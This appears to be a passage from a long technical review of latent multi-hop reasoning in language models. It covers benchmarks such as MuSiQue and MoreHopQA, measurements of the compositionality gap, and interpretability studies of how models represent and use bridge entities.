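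### Names, stated numbers and derived numbers

Some questions have numerical answers that the reader can copy from the text without deriving them. For example, one four-hop MuSiQue question requires identifying Aruba's continent and a Portuguese colony to find the number of Germans living in Brazil. The answer, 5 million, appears in one of the paragraphs. None of the collections includes a count of the questions that need a derived number, but their design allows a rough estimate.

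| Collection | Kinds of answer | Does any step produce a number or date that no document states? |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | In a sample of 100: 8 numbers, 9 dates, 6 yes/no, the rest mostly names | In some comparisons |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31% yes/no, 17% dates, the rest mostly films, people and places | In some comparisons |
| MuSiQue | Names, dates and numbers copied from a paragraph | No |
| CRiT-QA | As in MuSiQue, but invented | No |
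| MoreHopQA | 663 numbers, 216 dates and 239 words or letters, out of 1,118 | Yes, usually in the last step |
| BRIDGE | Free text | Possibly in comparative questions, about a fifth of the total |

MuSiQue excludes unstated values by design. Trivedi and colleagues removed every single-hop question whose answer did not appear in its paragraph, and they required each bridge between questions to be a named entity. CRiT-QA inherits this structure because it replaces one name with another. A model could therefore answer every question in both collections without working out a figure.

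A few HotpotQA questions do require inferring unstated values. One is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The paragraphs name the musicians but don't state the totals, so the reader has to count three in each band, although a guess of "yes" has a fair chance of being right. Comparisons made up 27 of 100 test questions that Yang and colleagues classified by hand, and many of those only require comparing two stated facts. Probably well under a quarter of the questions require deriving a number.

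One question in 2WikiMultiHopQA looks closer to the revenue example, but it can be answered without subtraction. It asks who lived longer, Theodor Haecker (4 June 1879 to 9 April 1945) or Harry Vaughan Watkins (10 September 1875 to 16 May 1945). Neither paragraph states an age at death, so the intended route seems to be to calculate both ages, 65 and 69, and compare them. But Watkins was born earlier and died later, so comparing the dates is enough to show that he lived longer.

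*MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses 97 templates to add a step of arithmetic, common sense or symbol handling to two-hop questions from the three older collections, so that a reader can't copy the answer from the text. For example, the answer to one original question is the date of birth of Louis XIV's father, 27 September 1601. The answer to the new version is the date three weeks later, 18 October 1601, which neither paragraph contains. People checked 1,408 of the new questions, which left 1,118 in the final collection. On a sample of 150, human readers answered 84 percent correctly on average.

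Schnitzler and colleagues tested five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4 Turbo. The models did well on the original questions and worse on the extended ones. Schnitzler and colleagues also asked the models each intermediate question separately. GPT-4 answered all the intermediate questions correctly for only 38.7 percent of the questions, and Llama 3 70B for 33.4 percent. Newer models would surely do better, but the design is still useful because each original question serves as a control for its extended version. LIT-RAGBench lacks this kind of control.

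Unlike the revenue question, the MoreHopQA question specifies which calculation to do, with the words "3 weeks after". The derived date is also the final answer, whereas X's 2024 revenue is an intermediate value that the model must use in a second step. Some MoreHopQA templates require things like the first letter of a person's name, and a mistake there is weak evidence about inference from documents.

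So these collections don't measure how often models fail on unstated values, and a model can score high on them while failing often. The methods for detecting shortcuts only partly work for this kind of failure. Removing one document at a time would expose the flaw in LIT-RAGBench's ranking question, because a model can answer it from the passage about Y alone. But suppose the question is which of the two firms had the higher revenue in 2024. The same method would miss a model that skips the division by 1.2 and uses X's 2025 figure, because that model still connects both documents.

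## How often do models that know every fact fail to combine them?

When a model gets a two-hop question wrong, it may have lacked one of the facts, or it may have had both and failed to combine them. The compositionality gap counts only the failures to combine. To measure it, researchers ask the model the combined question and also ask each component question separately. For the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the component questions are who performed "Imagine" and who John Lennon's spouse is. The gap is then

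$$\text{gap} = \frac{N(\text{both components right, combined answer wrong})}{N(\text{both components right})}$$

where N counts questions.

Suppose a model gets 200 two-hop questions and answers both component questions correctly for 120 of them. Among those 120, it gets 78 combined answers right and 42 wrong, so its gap is 42 / 120 = 35 percent. If it also gets 6 combined answers right among the other 80, by guessing or from memory, its overall accuracy is 84 / 200 = 42 percent. Its overall error rate of 58 percent is much larger than the gap because many of those errors come from missing facts.

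The measure assumes that a model knows a fact if it answers the component question correctly, but one right answer can be luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each fact in several wordings and counts it as known only if the model answers correctly and consistently. Between 15 and 44 percent of the questions that passed the usual check failed this stricter one, depending on the model. Leaving those questions out lowered the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable knowledge of the facts explains some of the failures, but most remain.

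### The gap in older and newer models

Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models consistently failed to combine facts that they could supply one at a time, according to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025). *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap persisted as models grew to 175 billion parameters.

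Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models with 18 kinds of task. Each prompt contains ten solved examples, such as book titles each followed by the author's year of birth, and then a new case for the model to complete. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent for the largest. Most of the drop came among the smaller models, and the gap did not shrink between the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4o had a gap of 49 percent. Reasoning models did better, but o4-mini still had a gap of 18 percent.

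Knowing the components was a poor predictor of combining them correctly. In a small Llama 3 model, the gap ranged from 20 to 100 percent depending on the task, and the share of questions where the model knew all the components had no correlation with the share where it also got the combined answer. A few of the tasks start from a number in the prompt. In one, the model has to add 100 to 922 and double the result, so the bridge, 1,022, is never stated. The overall figures cover that task and three others, which involve words, places and books, so the overall gap is not a measure of arithmetic.

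*Omanic* (2026) reports a similar result on its own multi-hop questions. When models had to answer directly, they missed about 40 percent of the questions whose components they had all answered correctly.

How developers train a model after pretraining also matters. (*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text.) Yu and colleagues tested open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about the dates of historical events. Three of the models knew between 88 and 90 percent of the individual facts. When asked which of two events more than 50 years apart came first, Qwen3-8B made no errors on 17 questions and Qwen2.5-7B made 3 on 25. DeepHermes-3, which its developers had trained to imitate written reasoning, made 9 on 19.

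With four or more facts per question, failures became much more common. Qwen2.5-7B got about 70 percent of the four-fact questions wrong. Putting four events in order requires four dates, but a model can look up each date independently, so these are not four-hop questions. The models could also write up to four sentences before answering, so the results don't isolate latent reasoning. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures and attributed 28 percent to formatting or scoring.

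### How memorised answers inflate success

A model can answer a combined question correctly without combining the facts. Many web pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model could associate the song directly with her and never use the name John Lennon. Its answer would still count as successful two-hop reasoning, making the gap look smaller than it is. Balesni and colleagues conclude from earlier research that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' success at answering real-world questions without writing out the steps.

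A model that still answers correctly when the question leaves out the song title or the word "performer" probably didn't need both hops. Balesni and colleagues dropped such questions before testing 19 models on real-world facts. Many models scored zero in most categories of question when they had to answer without writing out steps. When they could write out steps, most had some success in at least half of the categories. The gap between the two conditions may be narrowing as models get larger.

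SOCRATES, a test of latent reasoning that Yu and colleagues describe as free of shortcuts, leaves out questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training text. Even when models knew the component facts, their success varied widely with the type of entity. Some memorised answers may remain in the test, because nobody can search all the text used to train a commercial model.

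In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt avoids the problem by combining facts that nobody would normally put together. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but a web page is unlikely to connect the two. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent.

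| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

These figures count every wrong answer, including any where the model didn't know a component fact, so if Gemini 3 Pro didn't know some of the facts, its compositionality gap on two hops would be smaller than 40 percent. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions, but in later informal testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle roughly four or five hops without written steps, even when some of the facts were fairly rare.

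The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 depend on *filler tokens*, which are tokens with no useful content that Greenblatt adds after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. The bridge is still unwritten, but the network has several hundred extra positions in which to do intermediate work. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 rose from 17 to 31 percent on two-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Filler adds positions but no layers, so a shortage of layers can't have been the only thing limiting these models' scores.

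Google offers no way to switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text that the service did not return, which would make its scores too high.

### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts, using 693 sets of made-up characters and cities. In one set, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The combined question is where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers *fine-tuned* Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts, meaning that they trained the finished models further on them.

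Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, and the two facts of a set never appeared in the same document. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the combined question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn what such questions require. For the other 243 sets, the models saw only the separate facts in training and were then tested on the combined questions.

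All four models learned the facts and could combine them well when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately. Because accuracy alone could miss a weak ability, the researchers also checked the probability that Llama and Qwen assigned to the correct city. It was about the same as the probability they assigned to a city taken from another question.

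The order in which a network stores facts may explain only some of its failures to combine them. The network may fail if it stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, as in the example of Lennon's marriage. But if order were the only problem, about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training facts like "Russ's spouse is Hay" into roughly the first dozen layers of Llama and facts like "Hay was born in Showing" into the next dozen, then training the whole network on the combined questions. It still couldn't combine the facts in the test sets.

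The researchers also tried to teach the first hop directly. An extra training signal pushed the network to represent the bridge, Hay, in one of its middle layers as soon as it had processed "Russ's spouse". The network learned to do this for the questions in its training data, but not for new ones. Even if it had succeeded, the signal would not have trained it to use Hay for the second look-up, a weakness they acknowledge.

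Balesni and colleagues speculate that the network learns the bridge entity in two forms that don't match. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to do when "Hay" is in the input. Under this hypothesis, answering the combined question at once requires the network to look something up using the internal pattern that makes it output "Hay", which it has never had to do. Writing the intermediate step down avoids the problem because "Hay" then becomes part of the input. Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

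In that experiment, only the first fact was invented. For example, Llama 3 8B was taught that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. It had already learned about Scala in pretraining. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model answered about 20 percent of the combined questions correctly without written steps. Because the people are fictional, it can't have memorised the answers. This is firm evidence that language models can do some latent two-hop reasoning.

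Twenty percent is still low, given that the model knew both facts for roughly 64 percent of the combined questions. It answered over 99 percent of the questions about the invented facts and about 65 percent of those about the real ones. That implies a compositionality gap of about 70 percent, which is still very different from total failure. The mismatch hypothesis doesn't obviously explain the difference, because Scala is an output in one fact and an input in the other, just as Hay was. Balesni and colleagues say the result surprised them.

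### What the training text has to contain

Two later studies suggest that the difference depends on what the model has read about the bridge. Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch to control everything the models read. The training text described 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy, and details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. One group of people appeared only in plain biographies. For the other group, some of the text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group.

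Models trained only on plain biographies correctly answered 97 percent of questions about single facts and about 1 percent of two-hop questions. Adding the combined text to pretraining raised two-hop accuracy to as much as 76 percent, but only for the people who appeared in that text. For everyone else, it stayed at 1 or 2 percent under all nine ways of preparing the text. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at 1 or 2 percent, even for people who appeared in the combined text.

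The wording of the combined text also affected accuracy, which stayed at 2 percent when text that always named the friend was used alone but rose to 54 percent with text that left the name out. A model seems to get better at skipping the bridge only if its training text skips it too. Some of this improvement may be recall, since text that gives the birthday of someone's friend already combines the two facts. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

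In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested models on two-hop questions whose bridge had appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer and a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same layers more than once, both answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed a looped model that passes the bridge to its second loop as an ordinary input token. Two of the three versions of this design answered the questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. This fits the hypothesis about mismatched forms rather well, because the new design turns the bridge from an output back into an input.

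The success carried over only partly to normal language model training, in which the model learns to predict every token of the text. With that training, accuracy on these questions rose and then declined. The model could still recall both facts, but it got worse at the second hop.

These results may explain the Scala experiment. The fictional person was new to the model, but the model already knew Scala, which had presumably appeared in a lot of text that linked it to its creator, its users and other languages, sometimes without naming it. Hay had appeared only in a few isolated facts. If only the bridge needs such exposure, a model could combine a new fact about a person with an old fact about Scala and still fail with Russ and Hay. Nobody has tested this directly on a large model. Karmim and colleagues used models with at most 774 million parameters and only two kinds of relation between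 people. They also leave open whether related facts that occur near each other in ordinary text could have the same effect as their combined text.

### The same kinds of facts in a prompt

The failures described so far all involve stored facts. Models are much better at combining facts given in the prompt, so these failures don't show that a model would be useless for reading documents about a company absent from its pretraining data.

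Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the invented facts in the prompt, without fine-tuning. The facts about Russ and Hay were shuffled among facts from ten other sets. The model could now answer some of the combined questions immediately. The researchers suggest this is easier because the network doesn't have to retrieve anything from its stored knowledge, and attention can reach both facts directly.

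Fine-tuning on documents that contained both facts also raised accuracy above chance. This is weaker evidence of reasoning, because "Russ" and "Showing" then occur in the same document, and the model can learn to go straight from one to the other. Harmless extra details about Russ and Hay made little difference, but accuracy fell when facts from three other sets separated the two facts, and it returned to chance with ten other sets.

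In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between facts a model has stored and facts given in the prompt. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, such as the director of *Jaws* and then the director's year of birth. To prevent shortcuts, they removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't next to each other in the chain. They tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off and give detailed results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron.

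In one version, the model had to answer from memory, and the researchers used only chains for which it knew every fact. In another, the prompt stated all the facts but replaced the real names with invented ones, so the model couldn't answer from memory. The prompt also contained 16 other chains with the same relations, so the model couldn't find the answer just by looking for, say, the only year in the text.

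With two hops, all three models answered every question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37 to 64 percent when they had to recall the facts from memory. Accuracy from memory fell to 12 percent or less by four hops. With the facts in the prompt, all three models still scored 94 percent or more at three hops, but their accuracy fell with further hops. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99 percent at three hops to 81 at four, 58 at five and 29 at six, while DeepSeek was at chance by five hops and Nemotron by six.

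The models did best when the prompt stated the facts using real names, so that they could use both the prompt and their memory. On six-hop questions, they scored between 36 and 71 percent this way, compared with 4 to 29 percent from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 percent from memory alone. A question about a famous company may therefore be easier than the same question about an unknown one, even if the documents contain everything the model needs.

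Results about stored facts, such as the chance-level ones for Russ and Hay, are very weak evidence of how a model will answer questions about documents in its prompt. Large models can link two or three short statements in a prompt without writing out intermediate steps, so if such a model fails the revenue question, the number of hops alone is unlikely to be the reason.

### Why the graph test collapses at two hops

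Detkov and colleagues ran a second test with every fact in the prompt, and the same models did badly at combining them. The prompt describes a random network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of links such as "AB-CD", where each node has a two-letter label and about three links on average. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were right 99 to 100 percent of the time when asked to name a node one link away from a given node, but only 9 to 40 percent of the time when asked to name a node exactly two links away.

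In a network of this size, roughly seven or eight nodes are two links away from the start, so a random label would be right about 14 percent of the time. Some of the models scored no better than that. The same is true for three links, where the models scored 12 to 24 percent and a random label would be right nearly a quarter of the time. The models did no better on other versions of the question. When asked how many nodes were exactly two links away, no model was right more than 16 percent of the time.

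The paper gives no cause, but the word "exactly" may be one. It rules out the starting node and its direct neighbours as answers, and a model that follows two links can end up back at the start. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that followed two links at random and never checked would return to the start about one time in three and still be right about 65 percent of the time.

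How the question specifies the route probably matters more. "The director of *Jaws*" matches one statement in the prompt and leads to one person, whereas the graph question names only the starting node. The model has to choose one of about three neighbours, keep to that choice without writing it down, and then choose among that neighbour's links. The links are unnamed and can be read in either direction, so the label the model needs may be on either side of the hyphen. A network that activates all the neighbours at once has no obvious way to follow just one. Detkov and colleagues don't test these possibilities separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

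Greenblatt found that a strong model can easily combine facts given in its prompt when the steps are clear. Claude Opus 4.5 received a complete look-up table for each hop, such as a list of physics Nobel Prize winners by year. With the question and tables repeated several times, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75 percent of four-hop questions, without writing out any steps. Greenblatt notes that each hop in this task only requires an exact text match.

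The revenue question falls between the two kinds of task. It names the company and the year, and the documents use ordinary labelled facts, but it doesn't mention 2025 or division. The reader has to work out that X's 2024 revenue must be calculated from the 2025 figure, much as the reader of the graph has to find a route that the question doesn't give.

### When no sentence states the value

In all the prompt tests that went well, every hop ends at something stated in the prompt. A test in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) comes closer to requiring an unstated value. The prompt contains the birth years of three people, for example that Ann was born in 1987. Three more statements each link a new person's birth year to one already given, for example that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model then has to complete the sentence "Bob was born in the year of", using the statement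 about Ann's birth year and the one linking Bob's to it.

Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them straight after pretraining on a task about 100 tokens long. A model that picks one of the task's three years at random is right a third of the time. When the prompt directly stated the year they needed, the models found it at least 99 percent of the time. When they had to infer it from a statement that two years were the same, nearly all scored within five percentage points of random guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Other wordings and other kinds of fact gave much the same result.

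This shows that a model can be almost perfect at finding a stated value but close to guessing when it has to infer one, even with only seven sentences to read. It does not show that current commercial models fail this way. Allen-Zhu's models are small, and none had further training after pretraining. Most were trained on about one trillion tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as many. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill, and the perfect two-hop scores in ImplicitHop suggest that some have learned something very similar.

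| Test with all facts in the prompt | Models | What connects the facts | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detkov and colleagues, chains | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | Relations that the question names | 100% |
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Look-up tables | 100% with repeats |
| Allen-Zhu | Transformers with 8 billion parameters, after pretraining only | "Born in the same year as" | About 50% (guessing: 33%) |
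| Detkov and colleagues, naming a node | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | Unlabelled links, about three per node | 9–40% (guessing: about 14%) |

Bob's birth year also differs from X's 2024 revenue in one important way. The number 1987 is in the prompt, and the model only has to copy it from Ann to Bob. The number 100 million is nowhere in the documents and the model has to calculate it. Yu and colleagues included numerical questions in a small test with invented facts in the prompt, but Qwen2.5-7B answered the component questions correctly for only 1 of the 33, so the test says almost nothing about combining numbers. (Across all five types of question, they report that the model failed 88.9 percent of the 36 cases where it had the components right. Their figures for the separate types add up to 28 failures, which is 78 percent.)

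The best evidence on calculated values comes from questions about stored facts. Greenblatt asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Without written steps, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 86 percent of one set correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent. On a harder set, where the answer was the element whose atomic number equals the sum, accuracy fell to 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 36 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

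A model can look up the two numbers in parallel and then add them. To name the element, it then has to use the sum, which is written nowhere, for another lookup. The revenue question also has to be solved in sequence, with the division before the subtraction. It should be easier, because both facts are in the prompt and the last step is a small subtraction rather than a search through stored knowledge. But perfect scores on chains of stated facts don't establish whether a model can answer it without writing down the 100 million.

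## What happens inside a model that does not write down the intermediate step?

A model that completes "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" with "Yoko Ono" may have identified John Lennon first, or it may have gone straight from the song to her name. The output doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the vectors the network computes for each token in each layer, and sometimes change one to see whether the answer changes. This requires full access to the model, so nearly all of this work uses open models from 2024 or earlier, or small networks the researchers trained themselves. Most of it also concerns facts the model learned in training.

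### Looking for the bridge

After the last layer, a model multiplies the vector at the last position by a large matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. One way to interpret a vector from an earlier layer is to apply the same matrix to it and see which tokens score highest. This method, called the *logit lens*, shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for bridges, the unstated intermediate answers, in three Llama 2 models. Their collection, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They took the model's vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured how probable it made the first token of his name. Because a high probability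 might only mean that he is famous, they compared it with the probability after replacing the song with "Thriller", which someone else sings.

In the best layer, naming the right song made the bridge more probable in 71 percent of prompts for the model with 7 billion parameters, 72 percent for 13 billion and 78 percent for 70 billion. Changing the relation instead, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", gave 63, 64 and 76 percent.

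To test the second hop, the researchers shifted the same vector in the direction that makes Stevie Wonder's name more probable. If the model uses the bridge, this shift should bring its completion of the two-hop prompt closer to its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so for 64, 65 and 61 percent of prompts in the smallest, middle and largest models. Larger models were no better at using the bridge, although they were better at recalling it.

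The baseline for these percentages is 50, which chance alone would give. Suppose the right song affects some prompts and has no effect on the others, where the comparison is a coin toss. Then 71 percent would correspond to an effect on about 42 percent of the prompts, and 61 percent to an effect on about 22 percent.

In the smallest model, both effects occurred together in up to 46 percent of prompts. Yang and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 25 percent, but two unrelated events with rates of 71 and 64 percent would coincide about 45 percent of the time by chance. So the result is weak evidence that recalling the bridge leads the model to use it. There are also large differences between types of question that don't show in the averages. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model showed both effects in more than 64 percent of prompts.

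### Bridges that arrive too late

The logit lens can miss a bridge that an early layer encodes in some other form. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, therefore used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector from one run of the model into another. The second run has a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder, "x". The researchers overwrite the placeholder's vector with the one they want to read and let the model continue the text. If it goes on to describe John Lennon, they conclude that the vector encoded him. (The copied vector still passes through several layers before any text comes out, so those layers may contribute something of their own.)

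The researchers used this method to follow prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" through six models, after dropping any question that a model could answer from part of the wording. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the bridge became readable at the position of "Imagine" in 63 percent of the questions that the model answered correctly, around layer 27 on average. The answer became readable at the last position, "is", in 86 percent of them, around layer 31.

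Between these two stages, information has to move from "Imagine" to "is". The researchers checked this by blocking attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time and seeing whether the answer changed. Using this test and two ways of reading the vectors, they found such a transfer in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered questions, depending on the model, mostly in the middle layers.

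Biran and colleagues then examined questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. The bridge was readable in 41 to 78 percent of these, almost as often as in the questions answered correctly, so a missing bridge can't explain most of the failures. They suggest that the bridge often appears only after the layers that could have looked up Lennon's marriage.

They tested this by *back-patching*. They recorded a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the rest of the network again. This gives the model another chance to use layers it had already passed, with no new training. The table shows how often this could turn a wrong answer into a right one. The two figures in the last column are for patching at "Imagine" and at the last position.

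| Model (layers) | Bridge first readable, right answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 66% / 56% |
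| Pythia 12B (36) | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 63% / 62% |

The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs, so some successes may be due to chance. Nobody knows in advance which pair to use, and Biran and colleagues say written reasoning would be a far more effective way to get better answers.

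The evidence that lateness causes the failures is also mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later when the model failed than when it succeeded, but never by more than three layers on average. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. In one of those, Pythia 6.9B, the bridge was readable by layer 5, yet back-patching at "Imagine" had its highest success rate. A second pass through the same layers clearly helps, but perhaps not always because the bridge was late.

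### Answering with the bridge itself

In a third to two thirds of the failures, Patchscopes could decode the correct answer from the last position, although the model output something else. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) offer an explanation in *Back Attention*. They gave 568 prompts about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", to Llama 2 7B and compared its preference for three names per prompt. The model preferred the correct name (in this example, Leopold) in 52 percent of cases and the bridge (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42 percent. In the remaining 5 percent, it skipped the mother and preferred the person's own spouse (Mozart's wife, Constanze).

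Each position in the model can use only the text up to that point, so the vectors for "Mozart's mother" are the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is". In the upper layers, those vectors already make "Maria" a likely output. In the failures, the last position received this information around layer 28 of 32. The remaining layers made "Leopold" more probable, but "Maria" stayed ahead because they raised its probability too. This agrees only partly with Biran and colleagues. The upper layers do contain some knowledge of the second fact, but too few layers remain for that knowledge to make "Leopold" more probable than "Maria".

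Yu and colleagues then added a component called back attention. The model runs once as usual, then runs again with a lower layer able to attend to the vectors that higher layers computed at any position in the first run. For the Mozart prompt, the component learned to feed vectors from layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother" into layer 6 at the last position. On two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' collection, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 9 to 43 percent. The researchers trained the component on the tasks, but the original models had no training on them, so practice may account for part of the gain.

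### Why the second hop needs practice

Something other than a late bridge may also cause the failure. When Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, Llama still could not combine them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on small networks they trained from scratch.

The training data described 2,000 invented entities, each with 20 facts linking it to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. They built the questions from only 95 percent of the facts, which can be called *practised*. The other 2,000 facts, which appeared only individually, can be called *isolated*.

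After long training, the network correctly answered new two-hop questions that combined two practised facts. Later, it also began to answer questions whose first fact was isolated and whose second was practised. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the network had fully learned that fact. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, an earlier study with a similar set-up, also found that success on the second hop depended on the kinds of two-hop question in the training data.

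Zhang and colleagues first used the logit lens to find where each hop happens. By layer 5, the network represented the bridge at the position of the first relation (the equivalent of "performer"). From layer 5 on, the answer became more probable at the position of the second relation ("spouse").

Next they checked whether the problem lay in the bridge itself. They took a two-hop question and replaced the layer-5 vector for the bridge with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. For example, the vector for Lennon from "the author of *In His Own Write*" would go into the question about "Imagine". If the answer stays the same, the network represents Lennon in the same way whichever fact the vector comes from. As training went on, the answer stayed the same more often, first with vectors from practised facts and then with vectors from isolated ones. Both increases coincided with better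 accuracy on the matching two-hop questions. So the lower layers were eventually producing good bridges even from isolated facts.

That leaves the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only need to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge and have to use it to find the second fact. They had to learn to do this for practised facts, which appeared in two-hop training examples, but not for isolated ones.

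Two experiments support this account. In the first, a linear formula predicted the final vector from the layer-5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, which suggests that little reasoning happens between the two. The same kind of formula did much worse for two-hop questions. The second experiment, a more direct test, trained only the upper layers a little further on isolated facts, given as layer-5 vectors instead of ordinary tokens. Accuracy rose substantially on the two-hop questions the model had previously gotten wrong, even though this training included no two-hop questions.

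This is close to the hypothesis that Balesni and colleagues proposed for the invented couple Russ and Hay, that a network learns one form of an entity as an output and another, mismatched form as an input. It also explains why their rearrangement of the layers did not help, since putting a fact in a higher layer is no use if that layer has learned to find the fact only from ordinary text.

### Using the same layers twice

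If the lower layers can look up any fact and the upper layers can't, an obvious remedy is to send the bridge back through the lower layers. Zhang and colleagues did this by making the top four layers of their network identical to the bottom four, so the text in effect passes through the same four layers twice. Training these layers to look up facts from ordinary tokens then also affects how they handle the bridge on the second pass. For this to work, the bridge has to resemble an input token, and the network learned to represent it that way. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, the similarity between the bridge's vector in layer 5 and the same entity's vector in layer 1 was about zero without sharing layers and 0.81 with it.

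The researchers repeated the experiment with a Llama-style network and with natural-language facts from Wikidata. The table gives the accuracy of the looped networks.

| Looped network and data | Both facts practised | Only the first fact isolated | Only the second fact isolated | Both facts isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
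| GPT-2 style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

This seems to conflict with Zhang and Chen's result that an ordinary looped network answered almost none of its test questions. But their test used bridges that had appeared in no two-hop training question. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the second fact was isolated, but the entity it described usually had about 19 other facts that were not. The network had therefore already used nearly every entity as a bridge, though not with that fact. A loop may be enough only when the bridge is familiar. The people whom Karmim and colleagues kept out of their combined training text were also new as bridges.

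Repeating a model's layers in a loop more times may extend the method to longer chains. According to Venuto and Venuto's *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that networks with repeated layers could handle more hops than they had seen in training if they repeated the layers more often at test time. For models without loops, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of hops, while the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with it.

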